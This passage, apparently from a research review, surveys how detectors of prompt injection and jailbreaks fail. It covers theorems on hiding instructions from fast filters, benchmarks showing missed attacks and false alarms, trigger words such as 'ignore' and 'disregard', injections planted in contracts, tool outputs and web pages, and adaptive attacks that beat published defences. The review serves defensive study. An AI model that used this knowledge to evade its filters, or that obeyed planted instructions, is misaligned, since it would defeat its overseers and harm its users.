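Majumdar and Chavan accept Vassilev's conclusion about fixed guardrails but reply that developers can update theirs, which Vassilev also recommends. On an infinite attack surface, the defence can be incomplete in every round while the attacks it misses keep changing. If the surface is finite, updating doesn't explain why their conclusions differ from Vassilev's, because after the last repair the defence covers every attack and could stay fixed. The finite theorem therefore applies only where a complete defence is possible. Amer and colleagues point out that a perfect filter always exists for outputs of limited length, though it may be impractical to find or run.

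### Filters with less computing time than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove theorems in which the main obstacle is computing time. They assume that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are encrypted messages that are quick to write but take a long time to open, even with many processors.

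Under these assumptions, they prove that an attacker can hide a harmful instruction in a prompt that looks innocent. A specially built model has enough time to recover the instruction and follow it, but the filter can't distinguish the prompt from harmless ones. Further theorems cover slower, more powerful filters, but require the model to cooperate with the attacker through cryptographic keys. Another theorem covers filters that inspect outputs and may run for longer than the model, but it applies when harm depends on a measure that neither the model nor the filter can access.

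Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their specially built model may be contrived. They prove that some models defeat every fast filter, but they don't prove this for ordinary assistants. The closest practical case is a model whose supplier has planted a backdoor. The main theorem doesn't cover UniGuardian, because it runs the backend model on many masked copies of a prompt, but UniGuardian could still miss the hidden instruction. The theorems don't contradict Majumdar and Chavan, whose repair premise allows changes other than a better filter, such as replacing the model or removing its tools.

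Other impossibility results also have a narrow scope. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. They assume that a prompt's danger score varies continuously and that similar prompts receive similar rewrites. If the software leaves every safe prompt (one scoring below 0.5) unchanged, it must also leave some prompt scoring exactly 0.5 unchanged, so it can't make every prompt safe. They state that the result doesn't apply to classifiers that reject prompts.

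*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a theorem about backend models that represent instructions and data in the same way. Training can improve their average behaviour but can't guarantee resistance to the worst attack. The theorem supports David C's doubt that prompt injection will ever have a fix like the one for SQL injection, but it doesn't show how well a separate detector can work.

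### Average errors and controls on actions

A filter can have infinitely many possible errors and still have a tiny error rate. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed distribution of outputs, some filter blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as desired. It passes the permitted strings from a large enough finite list and blocks everything else. The proof doesn't give a practical way to build the list, but it does mean that only measurement can determine how often an ordinary detector fails in normal use.

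Attackers don't draw their texts from a fixed distribution, so a filter with a low average error can still allow large losses. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who gets past the filter half the time and causes $10,000 of damage each time. The expected loss is $5 per use, even if the filter almost never makes a mistake on other users' texts. The impossibility theorems don't imply that a particular attacker will find a gap, and they don't provide an estimate of how long the search would take.

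Controls on actions can provide guarantees that text filters can't. No algorithm can decide from the text of every possible program whether it will delete a file. But a monitor that sees every action and can stop it in time can prevent deletion by blocking the delete command. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a related theorem for agents. It covers systems that, as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, withdraw every tool an injection could call. In these systems, injections that make a single tool call are harmless, whatever the agent's plan. The agent also loses those tools for legitimate work, so a developer must decide which tasks can continue without them.

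## Independent benchmarks: attacks missed on unfamiliar data

Ayub and Majumdar pooled several datasets and randomly split the prompts into 80% for training and 20% for testing. With this kind of split, the test prompts are new to the classifier but come from the same datasets as the training prompts. If one dataset contains mostly attacks and another mostly harmless text, the classifier can score well just by learning to tell which dataset a prompt came from.

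Suppose one dataset has 1,000 attacks typed by players of a hacking game and another has 1,000 harmless business emails. All of the emails but none of the attacks start with a subject line. A classifier that flags any text without a subject line would get all 400 test prompts in a random split right. On a third dataset of 1,000 emails, half of them with an injected instruction, it would miss all 500 attacks. It would also flag every ordinary question typed into a chatbot, and testing on the random split would not reveal either problem.

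### Leaving one dataset out

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much random splits inflate a detector's scores. The test used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, injections in emails and tool responses, and ordinary text. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, leaving 17. Six of these contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a detector that recognises the dataset can often infer the label.

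The detectors were linear probes, which use a weighted sum of a language model's activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes a text) to decide whether the text is an attack. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained a probe on 16 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every dataset had been the test set.

Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with one dataset left out at a time, a drop of 8.4 percentage points. Across the four models that Fomin tested in full, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

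For six datasets that came with their own test portions, the probe's accuracy with and without training on the same dataset differed by 1.2 to 25.4 points. On a collection of password-extraction attempts, the probe missed 0.5% of attacks when it had trained on other prompts from the collection and 20.6% when it had not. On the Enron collection of business emails, its false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% without such training. Shire and Kim likewise report that detectors with an F1 above 0.96 on familiar data flagged many harmless prompts about security.

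Part of the 8.4-point drop may come from pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes. The overall AUC falls if one probe generally gives higher scores than another, even if each ranks its own test prompts well. The best threshold did vary between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. But some probes also ranked prompts badly within a single dataset. The AUC on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and code, was only 0.655.

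To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Fomin trained a probe on these features and measured how much each feature's weight shrank when one dataset was left out of the training data. For example, a feature whose weight fell from 2.0 to 0.3 would retain 15% of its weight. Fomin counted a feature as a dataset shortcut if it retained less than half its weight in the worst case.

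By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The share on Llama rose from 14% with a cut-off of 30% to 56% with a cut-off of 70%. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

These shortcuts don't fully explain the drop in performance, and Fomin doesn't claim that they cause it. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points.

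A high score on a left-out dataset can also mislead. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which places injections in tool responses, while the probe on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none. InjecAgent has no harmless examples, and none of the harmless datasets consists of tool conversations. The Llama probe may therefore have detected the unfamiliar format rather than the injections. If so, it would flag clean tool responses too.

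### Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard and a model as judge

Fomin also ran three detectors that needed no training on the benchmark: Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3, and Llama-3.1-8B with a prompt asking whether the input was safe. The table gives the share of indirect attacks that each caught, and the share that Fomin's probe caught with its threshold set to the same FPR:

| Detector | FPR | Indirect attacks caught | Caught by the probe at that FPR |
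|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |

Fomin writes that the probe outperformed all three on indirect attacks at matched false positive rates, but Prompt Guard 2 did better than the probe at a false positive rate of 0.4%. Llama Guard's result is unsurprising for a classifier of harmful content, and it caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 41,824 attack runs against agents, also reports that chat-safety classifiers transfer poorly to injections in an agent's environment.

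The judge's 7.1% is weak evidence about judges in general. On a smaller sample, Fomin tried four prompts with the same model, and recall ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt with 93% recall gave the model the role of a security analyst, but the model then also flagged 91.1% of clean BIPIA emails. The best usable prompt included three worked examples and caught 46.0% of indirect attacks at an FPR of 3.5%.

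Prompt Guard 2 also caught every password-extraction attempt. But all of these attempts include the same system prompt, which forbids the model to reveal the password, and Fomin's software passed that prompt to the detector along with the attack. The system prompt alone may have triggered the detections.

Fomin left Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard out of the InjecAgent test because neither can represent a conversation with tools. An agent's input marks which text came from a tool and includes schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of each tool and the inputs it accepts. Prompt Guard 2 accepts one plain string with no place for schemas. Llama Guard requires messages that strictly alternate between a user and an assistant, so a tool's response has no role of its own. So neither can compare a tool's response with the tools available to the agent, though both can still scan the response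 as ordinary text, as Prompt Guard 2 did in Liu's test on AgentDojo.

### Three tests outside the training data

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several kinds of detector on the same small collection and compared them on different test sets. The training data consisted of 694 prompts from AdvBench (harmful requests), JailbreakBench (harmful and harmless requests) and a public injection dataset from the company deepset. Another 149 prompts from these sources served as a familiar test. Three further tests were out-of-distribution, meaning that their data came from sources absent from training:

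- The broad test has 384 harmful requests from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions.
- The hard-negative test has 339 injections and 339 harmless prompts from NotInject, which contain words typical of attacks.
- The standard injection test has 3,986 prompts from the company Qualifire, half of them attacks.

The simplest detector used word frequencies and the next used embeddings. Two more were fine-tuned encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Akinrele and Gowda also combined RoBERTa with hand-written rules that look for signs such as an attempt to imitate a system message. The table shows recall at a 1% FPR, averaged over three training runs:

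| Detector | Familiar | Broad | Hard-negative | Standard injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 27.6% | 11.1% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| Embeddings | 50.8% | 18.7% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| RoBERTa | 55.1% | 43.6% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| DeBERTa | 74.4% | 33.7% | 35.2% | 9.8% |
| RoBERTa with rules | 56.3% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 11.8% |

DeBERTa was best on familiar data and the hard-negative test, while RoBERTa with rules was best on the other two. The ranking also depends on the measure. By macro-F1, which averages the F1 for attacks and for harmless prompts, the word-frequency detector did best on the hard-negative test, scoring 0.81 to DeBERTa's 0.73. But when Akinrele and Gowda added indicators for suspicious phrases, its recall at a 1% FPR fell from 23.2% to 1.1%, presumably because NotInject's harmless prompts contain such phrases too.

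LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit built around ProtectAI's second injection classifier, showed the same instability, though it was not trained on this data. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 33.3% of attacks in the standard injection test, more than any detector Akinrele and Gowda trained, but only 0.3% in the hard-negative test.

Some of these rankings are uncertain. The familiar test has only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% FPR limit allows no false alarms. DeBERTa's recall on the hard-negative test had a standard deviation of 19 points over the three runs, which makes its lead there unreliable. The drop in DeBERTa's recall from 74.4% on familiar data to 9.8% on standard injections is too large to attribute to chance, but the training set had only 694 prompts, and a detector with more varied training might lose less.

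Recall is low because a few harmless prompts score higher than most of the attacks. Akinrele and Gowda instead suspect poor calibration, meaning that the scores don't match the real probability of an attack, and suggest rescaling the scores. Rescaling could help an operator choose a threshold, but it wouldn't improve the figures in the table. Recall at a fixed FPR depends only on the order of the scores, which the proposed rescaling doesn't change.

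The table also assumes that the operator can set the threshold on the new data. With the thresholds Biswas fixed on standalone prompts, three released detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the dataset. They gave the missed attacks an average probability of 1% or less, so a modestly lower threshold would have caught few of them.

A detector can make such misses and still do well on a common calibration check. In a test on 838 documents, 60 of which contained harmful instructions, one version of Prompt Guard 2 had an average calibration error of only 0.06, but its error on the 60 attacks alone was 0.91. The average was low because most of the documents were clean and the detector scored them correctly.

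### Different benchmarks, different winners

Liu tested 15 released detectors on injections in tool outputs from two benchmarks that simulate agents, AgentDojo and the customer service benchmark τ-bench. To get outputs that were certain to be clean, Liu replayed each benchmark's correct sequence of tool calls without a language model. Liu then replayed the calls with attacks in the data to find which outputs the attacks changed. In τ-bench, Liu hid the attacks in product names.

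Detector rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench had a Kendall correlation of 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, a detector that beat another on AgentDojo would also beat it on τ-bench about 64% of the time. The correlation between AgentDojo and BIPIA was 0.01, so a detector's rank on one did not help predict its rank on the other. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector Prismor caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench.

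AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, much like the direct injections Prismor's developers trained it on, while most attacks in τ-bench and BIPIA don't. The best detector on both agent benchmarks was one that Horizon Labs trained on documents and tool responses containing planted instructions. It caught 82.2% of attacks in AgentDojo and 100% in τ-bench, but only 37.7% in BIPIA.

Nearly every detector missed most instructions to do something harmless but unrelated to the user's task. PIGuard, whose training data included BIPIA's documents, caught 93% of those in BIPIA. The next best detector caught 39%, and the others for which Liu gives this breakdown caught at most 20%.

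### Comparing each text with its own clean copy

A test can remove dataset shortcuts by including every text twice, once with an injection and once without. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, did this with legal contracts. They inserted nine instructions telling an automated reviewer to misreport or ignore a contract's terms, then tested 11 detectors. At a 1% false positive rate, the best detector caught 31.5% of the attacks in public contracts and 38.0% in a private collection. A text search for five patterns caught 22.2%.

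Long documents can hide attacks that a detector would otherwise catch. ProtectAI's first detector flagged three of the four plainly worded attacks when tested on them alone, but flagged those three only 2% of the time when they were inside contracts. No detector that passed most clean contracts caught more than two of the five attacks in legal or editorial language, even alone, so length was not the main obstacle to detecting these.

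Heimann and colleagues also inserted harmless clauses into contracts to check whether detectors were responding to the attack or just to the edit. Horizon Labs' detector flagged 54% of contracts containing legal-language attacks that it had recognised when they were presented alone. It also flagged 38% of contracts with a harmless clause inserted instead.

Large language models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, with Claude Opus 4.8 checking its alarms, caught 90.0% of the attacks and flagged none of the clean contracts in the private collection. Heimann and colleagues wrote the detection prompt for this kind of attack, so the result shows what a capable model can do with suitable instructions, not how LLM judges perform in general.

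In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages, most of them around injections found on real websites. On HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra's figures imply that it caught about 97% of attacks while flagging 14% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of clean pages but missed about a fifth of attacks.

Results also changed when detectors received the same page in a different format. When models read Markdown instead of HTML, recall on several less obvious kinds of attack fell by 14 to 16 points, but recall on explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions fell by only 4. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best text format and 87.7% when an alarm in any of three formats counted as a detection.

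Chen and colleagues' method of finding attacks probably inflates recall. They selected candidate pages using an existing classifier and a list of text patterns. Three language models then voted on whether each page contained an injection, and one of them, GPT-5.5, was also among the models tested. The benchmark therefore excludes attacks that these filters missed.

### Attack types and channels

These studies cover different combinations of attack and channel:

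| Study | Attack types | Channels | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections, password extraction | User prompts, emails, tables, code, tool responses | Web pages, images, clean tool responses |
| Akinrele and Gowda | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections | Standalone prompts | Documents, tool outputs, images |
| Biswas | Direct injections, jailbreaks, harmful or behaviour-changing instructions in documents | Standalone prompts, emails, tables | Tool outputs, web pages, images |
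| Liu | Injections that trigger actions, unrelated tasks or altered answers | Simulated tool outputs, emails, tables, code | Users' own attacks, images, tool outputs from real systems |
| Heimann and colleagues | Orders to misreport or skip terms, false claims that a review is complete | English-language contracts | Visually hidden text, false statements without instructions |
| Chen and colleagues | 24 types of injection | Web pages as text and screenshots | Users' own attacks, tool outputs other than web pages |

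None of the six covers the backdoor triggers that UniGuardian detects best. Leaving out one dataset at a time doesn't fill such gaps, because it tests a detector only on differences among the datasets already in the collection. Fomin notes that if those datasets resemble one another, the method will still underestimate how much performance drops in real use.

Overall recall also depends on the mix of attacks in the benchmark. Biswas measured the larger Prompt Guard 2's recall at 99% on jailbreaks and 31% on behaviour-changing instructions in documents. At those rates, its overall recall on a test set of these two attack types would be 92% if 90% were jailbreaks, and 38% if 10% were. A fixed test set can't show which mix an application will face, or how that mix will change.

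A benchmark of fixed attacks can't show what happens when an attacker revises a failed attempt. Chen and colleagues replayed injections from their benchmark against seven agents, and at most 4% succeeded. After an automated attacker revised the injections in response to each agent's behaviour, between 31% and 95% succeeded.

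## Independent benchmarks: false alarms on harmless text

Shire and Kim gave a simple detector a request for help writing a system prompt for a legal research tool that would resist hijacking. The detector put the probability of an injection at 0.85. This is an example of over-defence, because the request is harmless but its wording resembles an attack. A benchmark can measure over-defence using only harmless prompts, so that every alarm is an error.

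### How classifiers come to rely on trigger words

Shire and Kim's detector is a logistic regression on word frequencies, so it is easy to inspect how each word affects the result. Like Rao and colleagues' classifier, it scores each word by its frequency in the prompt and its rarity elsewhere. It then multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results. The weights for "disregard" and "system" are 5.18 and 5.11. Suppose both words score 0.3 in a short prompt. Together they add 3.09 to the total, which multiplies the odds of an injection by e^3.09, or about 22. If the chance of an attack based on the rest of the prompt were 10%, these two words would raise it to 71%.

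Training produces such weights because they reduce the loss. "Disregard" is common in attacks and rare in ordinary requests, so the word helps separate the two in the training data. But people also use words like it when they discuss AI and security. Shire and Kim found that, of 872 harmless prompts on such topics, 22.7% contained words associated with overriding instructions and 39.2% referred to systems, tools or context.

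A neural network's weights are harder to interpret. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) gave ProtectAI's second detector a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. The detector flagged it, with its attention concentrated on the word "ignore". High attention to a word doesn't prove that the word caused the detector to flag the question, so Li and Liu also built a test set around words like "ignore".

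### NotInject and PIGuard

The test set was NotInject, a collection of 339 harmless prompts that Akinrele and Gowda later used. To find trigger words, Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of harmless prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and Li and Liu checked them all by hand.

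These are some of their results, with GPT-4o prompted to act as a detector:

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI, second version | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
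| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Li and Liu describe ProtectAI's 57% accuracy on NotInject as close to random guessing. But a detector can score well on this set by rarely raising an alarm. Llama Guard 3 had a nearly perfect score on NotInject but missed most attacks.

Prompt Guard also flagged 73.2% of the other harmless prompts, so trigger words can't be its main problem. Jacob and colleagues found that it classified even a greeting as an injection. Its developers told them that its "jailbreak" label was closer to what they meant by injection, and counting only that label gave the 2.9% FPR mentioned earlier.

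InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector, which they later renamed PIGuard. They trained it to avoid trigger-word errors as follows:

1. Train a classifier on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections.
2. Give the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flags reveals a bias.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of the flagged tokens.
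4. Add these texts to the training data and train a new classifier from scratch.

This reduced the share of NotInject prompts flagged from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. When Li and Liu continued training the old classifier instead of retraining from scratch, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject prompts.

The test probably overstates the method's benefit, because Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write both the extra training texts and the NotInject prompts, using the same instructions. On other harmless prompts, the false positive rate fell only from 18.6% to 14.3%. Li and Liu report that InjecGuard beat the best open-source detector by 30.8%, which is the relative improvement in average accuracy, from 63.8% to 83.5%. *PIGuard*, the conference version of the paper (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives the margin as 30.4%.

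Some classifiers now raise few or no false alarms on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports none for LLaDA-Guard and rates of at most 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, whether the prompts contained one, two or three trigger words. Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. These are general safety classifiers, so, like Llama Guard 3, they may do well partly because they are not very sensitive to injections.

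PIGuard's own results have varied widely. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own detector. PIGuard flagged an average of only 0.7% of clean texts, but it missed 70% of attacks. It missed 3% of those in TaskTracker, which Li and Liu had drawn on for training, and at least 97% in five of the other seven attack sets. In the same study, DataSentinel flagged every clean document in two sets of long texts and at most 1% in four sets of short ones. This supports the earlier explanation that long texts distract its detection model from returning the secret key.

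### PromptShield's case for very low false positive rates

Because attacks are rare, Jacob and colleagues doubt that any model provider would accept a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use. To reduce false alarms on ordinary chat, they included chat in PromptShield's training data and compared the result with a version trained only on text from applications.

With both versions' thresholds set to flag 0.05% of clean application text, the version trained without chat flagged 0.32% of chat messages, and the version trained with chat flagged 0.06%. But the version trained with chat also caught fewer attacks, 53.7% compared with 70.9%. A developer who screens only one application's data might therefore do better without chat in the training set.

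Larger models generally did better. At an FPR of 1%, a detector with 61 million parameters caught 7.6% of attacks and one with 8 billion caught 94.8%, although a model with 223 million parameters beat one with 751 million. More training data also helped at a 1% FPR, but at 0.05%, 5,000 training examples worked as well as 20,000. Results at 0.05% depend on very few prompts, since that rate would mean only six false alarms if half of the roughly 24,000 test examples were clean.

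Measuring recall at a fixed, low FPR has since become common. Liu, Fomin, and Akinrele and Gowda all did so in the tests described in the previous section.

### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim's PIDS-Bench, published in September 2026, tests both kinds of error. They trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts: the logistic regression on word frequencies and two neural networks, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. They also tested four released detectors without further training. Besides a familiar test set of 3,918 prompts, the benchmark has five stress sets:

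- 1,472 hard harmless prompts that resemble attacks
- 405 attacks with disguised characters
- 2,000 prompts about medicine, law, finance and code, half of them attacks
- 1,998 prompts in altered formats, such as JSON, half of them attacks
- 2,297 prompts that compare six kinds of attack

Three public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions supplied 872 of the hard harmless prompts. Shire and Kim selected these by topic, such as security or system prompts, not because a detector had flagged them. They wrote the other 600 by hand to be especially difficult. An audit of 200 found three that were not clearly harmless, far too few to explain the results below.

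| Detector | F1 on familiar test | Hard harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged in altered formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 40.9% | 96.5% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47.0% | 98.8% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 38.3% | 98.7% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI, second version | 0.904 | 21.6% | 90.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80.4% | 97.0% | 100% |
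| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.539 | 15.2% | 32.4% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 0.569 | 18.0% | 48.4% | 22.2% |

All these results use a threshold of 0.5 or the detector's default. The familiar test favours the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained, because its prompts resemble their training data. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in that test, but 31.4% of the hard prompts from public collections and 48.1% of the hand-written ones.

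Shire and Kim infer that over-defence comes from training specifically on injections, because Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard raised the fewest false alarms. But these two classifiers also caught the fewest attacks on the familiar test, so they may just flag less text overall. Shire and Kim also describe Prompt Guard 2 as a general safety classifier, but Meta designed it to recognise attempts to override instructions.

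#### Why changing the threshold did not help

Shire and Kim trained each of their three detectors five times with different random seeds and tried thresholds from 0 to 1. No combination of seed and threshold gave any detector both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the familiar test and an FPR of at most 10% on the public hard prompts. Among settings that met the F1 target, the lowest average FPR was 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for word frequencies and 27.7% for DistilBERT. The lowest FPR in a single run was 12.3%, with DistilBERT.

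These errors are hard to avoid because the detectors often give harmless prompts high injection scores. In one run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32.1% of the hard harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9. As with Akinrele and Gowda's detectors, rescaling the scores wouldn't help.

An operator could still reduce false alarms by accepting more missed attacks. When Shire and Kim used the hard prompts to choose thresholds, they found one at which DistilBERT flagged at most 5% of those prompts, but it then caught only 78.9% of attacks on the familiar test. The negative result therefore depends on requiring a high F1, although few operators would want to miss about a fifth of attacks that closely resemble the training data.

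#### Extra harmless examples in training

Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts with security-related wording to the training data and retrained both neural networks:

| Detector | Hand-written prompts flagged, before and after | Public prompts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

The extra examples resembled the hand-written prompts and almost eliminated false alarms on them, but they barely reduced false alarms on the public prompts. Adding between 100 and 419 examples did not consistently change the public results. Even DistilBERT's improvement on public prompts could be chance, because results varied so much between seeds. In a benchmark that pooled both groups, false alarms would have fallen by about half.

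Shire and Kim did not try adding examples from public collections, so training might still solve the problem. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) report in *CAPTURE* that training on data generated for specific application contexts greatly reduced both false alarms and missed attacks, though their main tests used data from the same framework.

DeBERTa-v3's false alarms depended partly on the form of the prompts. It flagged 59.1% of public prompts with explicit instructions, such as a request to play a role, and 24.7% of the others. It also flagged a larger share of the prompts from LMSYS, a collection absent from its training data (37.0%), than from two collections that had supplied harmless training examples (18.3% and 4.7%).

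Shire and Kim's training data may also have contributed. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten every harmless training prompt from the public collections, so the detectors may have learned to associate GPT-4o-mini's writing style with safety. That can't be the whole explanation, because DistilBERT flagged only 0.2% of harmless medical texts from an outside collection.

#### Disguised attacks, specialised subjects and formats

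The disguised attacks have digits or similar-looking characters in place of some letters, or contain invisible characters. Shire and Kim's detectors caught at least 96.5% of them, but had been trained on the same kinds of disguise. The set includes no harmless text with these disguises, so a detector could score well by flagging unusual characters. Oblakov and colleagues found a trade-off between catching disguised attacks and avoiding false alarms when they trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro on disguised text.

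DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks about medicine, law and finance, but only 43.5% of those about code. It flagged 2.9% of harmless texts about code, so a test of false alarms alone would not have revealed the missed attacks. On legal text, it caught 99.2% of attacks but also flagged 25.4% of harmless texts. This false alarm rate varied greatly between training runs, but the word-frequency detector's rate was almost the same, at 25.2%.

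Changing the format of hard harmless prompts made false alarms much more common. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 71.9% of them when Shire and Kim wrapped them in JSON, a common data format for tools, and 91.8% when they added an opening that resembled a system prompt. The second figure is a less reliable measure of over-defence because such an opening can make a prompt's intent ambiguous.

#### From a stress test to ordinary traffic

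The high error rates in PIDS-Bench apply to deliberately difficult prompts. Suppose 5% of an application's harmless inputs resembled the public hard prompts and the rest resembled the familiar test. DeBERTa-v3's FPR would be 0.05 × 31.4% + 0.95 × 1.2%, or about 2.7%, which is far below 31.4% but still too high for many uses. A help desk for security engineers would receive a much larger share of difficult prompts.

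PIDS-Bench also covers only single prompts in English, so it can't measure how often detectors raise false alarms in other languages or in multi-turn conversations. Its attacks are fixed, so it doesn't test detectors against attackers who adapt.

### Unfamiliar documents and tool outputs

Harmless text doesn't need to mention security to cause false alarms. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, trained three small models to detect instructions inserted into documents. They used documents from two question-answering collections, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and tested each detector on 900 clean documents from each collection:

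| Model | Trained on SQuAD: FPR on SQuAD / TriviaQA | Trained on TriviaQA: FPR on TriviaQA / SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0% / 12.4% | 0.2% / 0.4% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0% / 27.3% | 0% / 18.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0% / 11.1% | 0.1% / 6.1% |

False alarms were rare on documents similar to the training data and usually much more common on others. The SQuAD-trained detectors still caught at least 90% of each kind of attack in TriviaQA documents, so testing only on attacks would not have revealed the false alarms. Chen and colleagues suggest that SQuAD causes fewer false alarms because its text is more fluent. TriviaQA documents include leftover page titles, menu items and formatting markers, which a detector trained on clean paragraphs may flag as inserted text.

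Reducing the share of injected documents in the training data lowered the false positive rate in most cases, but recall fell by more. General language models also raised false alarms on the same documents. When simply asked whether a document contained an injection, Llama-3-8B flagged 2.6% of clean SQuAD documents and 76.1% of clean TriviaQA documents. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged at most 0.2% of either set, although it had flagged nearly all of NotInject.

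Liu measured false alarms on the clean tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the AgentDojo outputs, including a message confirming that a password had been updated. An agent often needs several tool outputs to finish a task, so 59.8% of tasks had at least one false alarm. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged only 0.6% of outputs and would have interrupted 2.1% of tasks.

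A detector's FPR on ordinary text did not reliably predict its FPR on tool outputs. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of tool outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to raise many on the other. The Kendall correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.67 when detectors were ranked by false alarms, compared with 0.28 when they were ranked by attacks caught. An operator could therefore learn more about a detector's false alarms by testing it on another agent's tool outputs than by testing it on emails.

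The harm from a false alarm depends on what the application does next. Liu assumes that the user's task fails whenever an output is flagged, because the application discards the output or stops to ask a person. Chen and colleagues removed only the sentences that a detector flagged. On clean TriviaQA documents, this left Llama-3-8B's accuracy almost unchanged, at 78.0% compared with 77.8% without the filter. Long documents often contain enough other text to answer the question, but if the filter removes a one-line confirmation from a tool, no text is left.

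## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

In an adaptive test, unlike a test on a fixed set of attacks, the attacker sees how each attempt failed and can revise the attack. The result is the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, reports tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that testers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed their attacks on some user tasks and measured success on others, so the 81% doesn't just reflect attacks fitted to the test tasks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adapted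 attacks overcame 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

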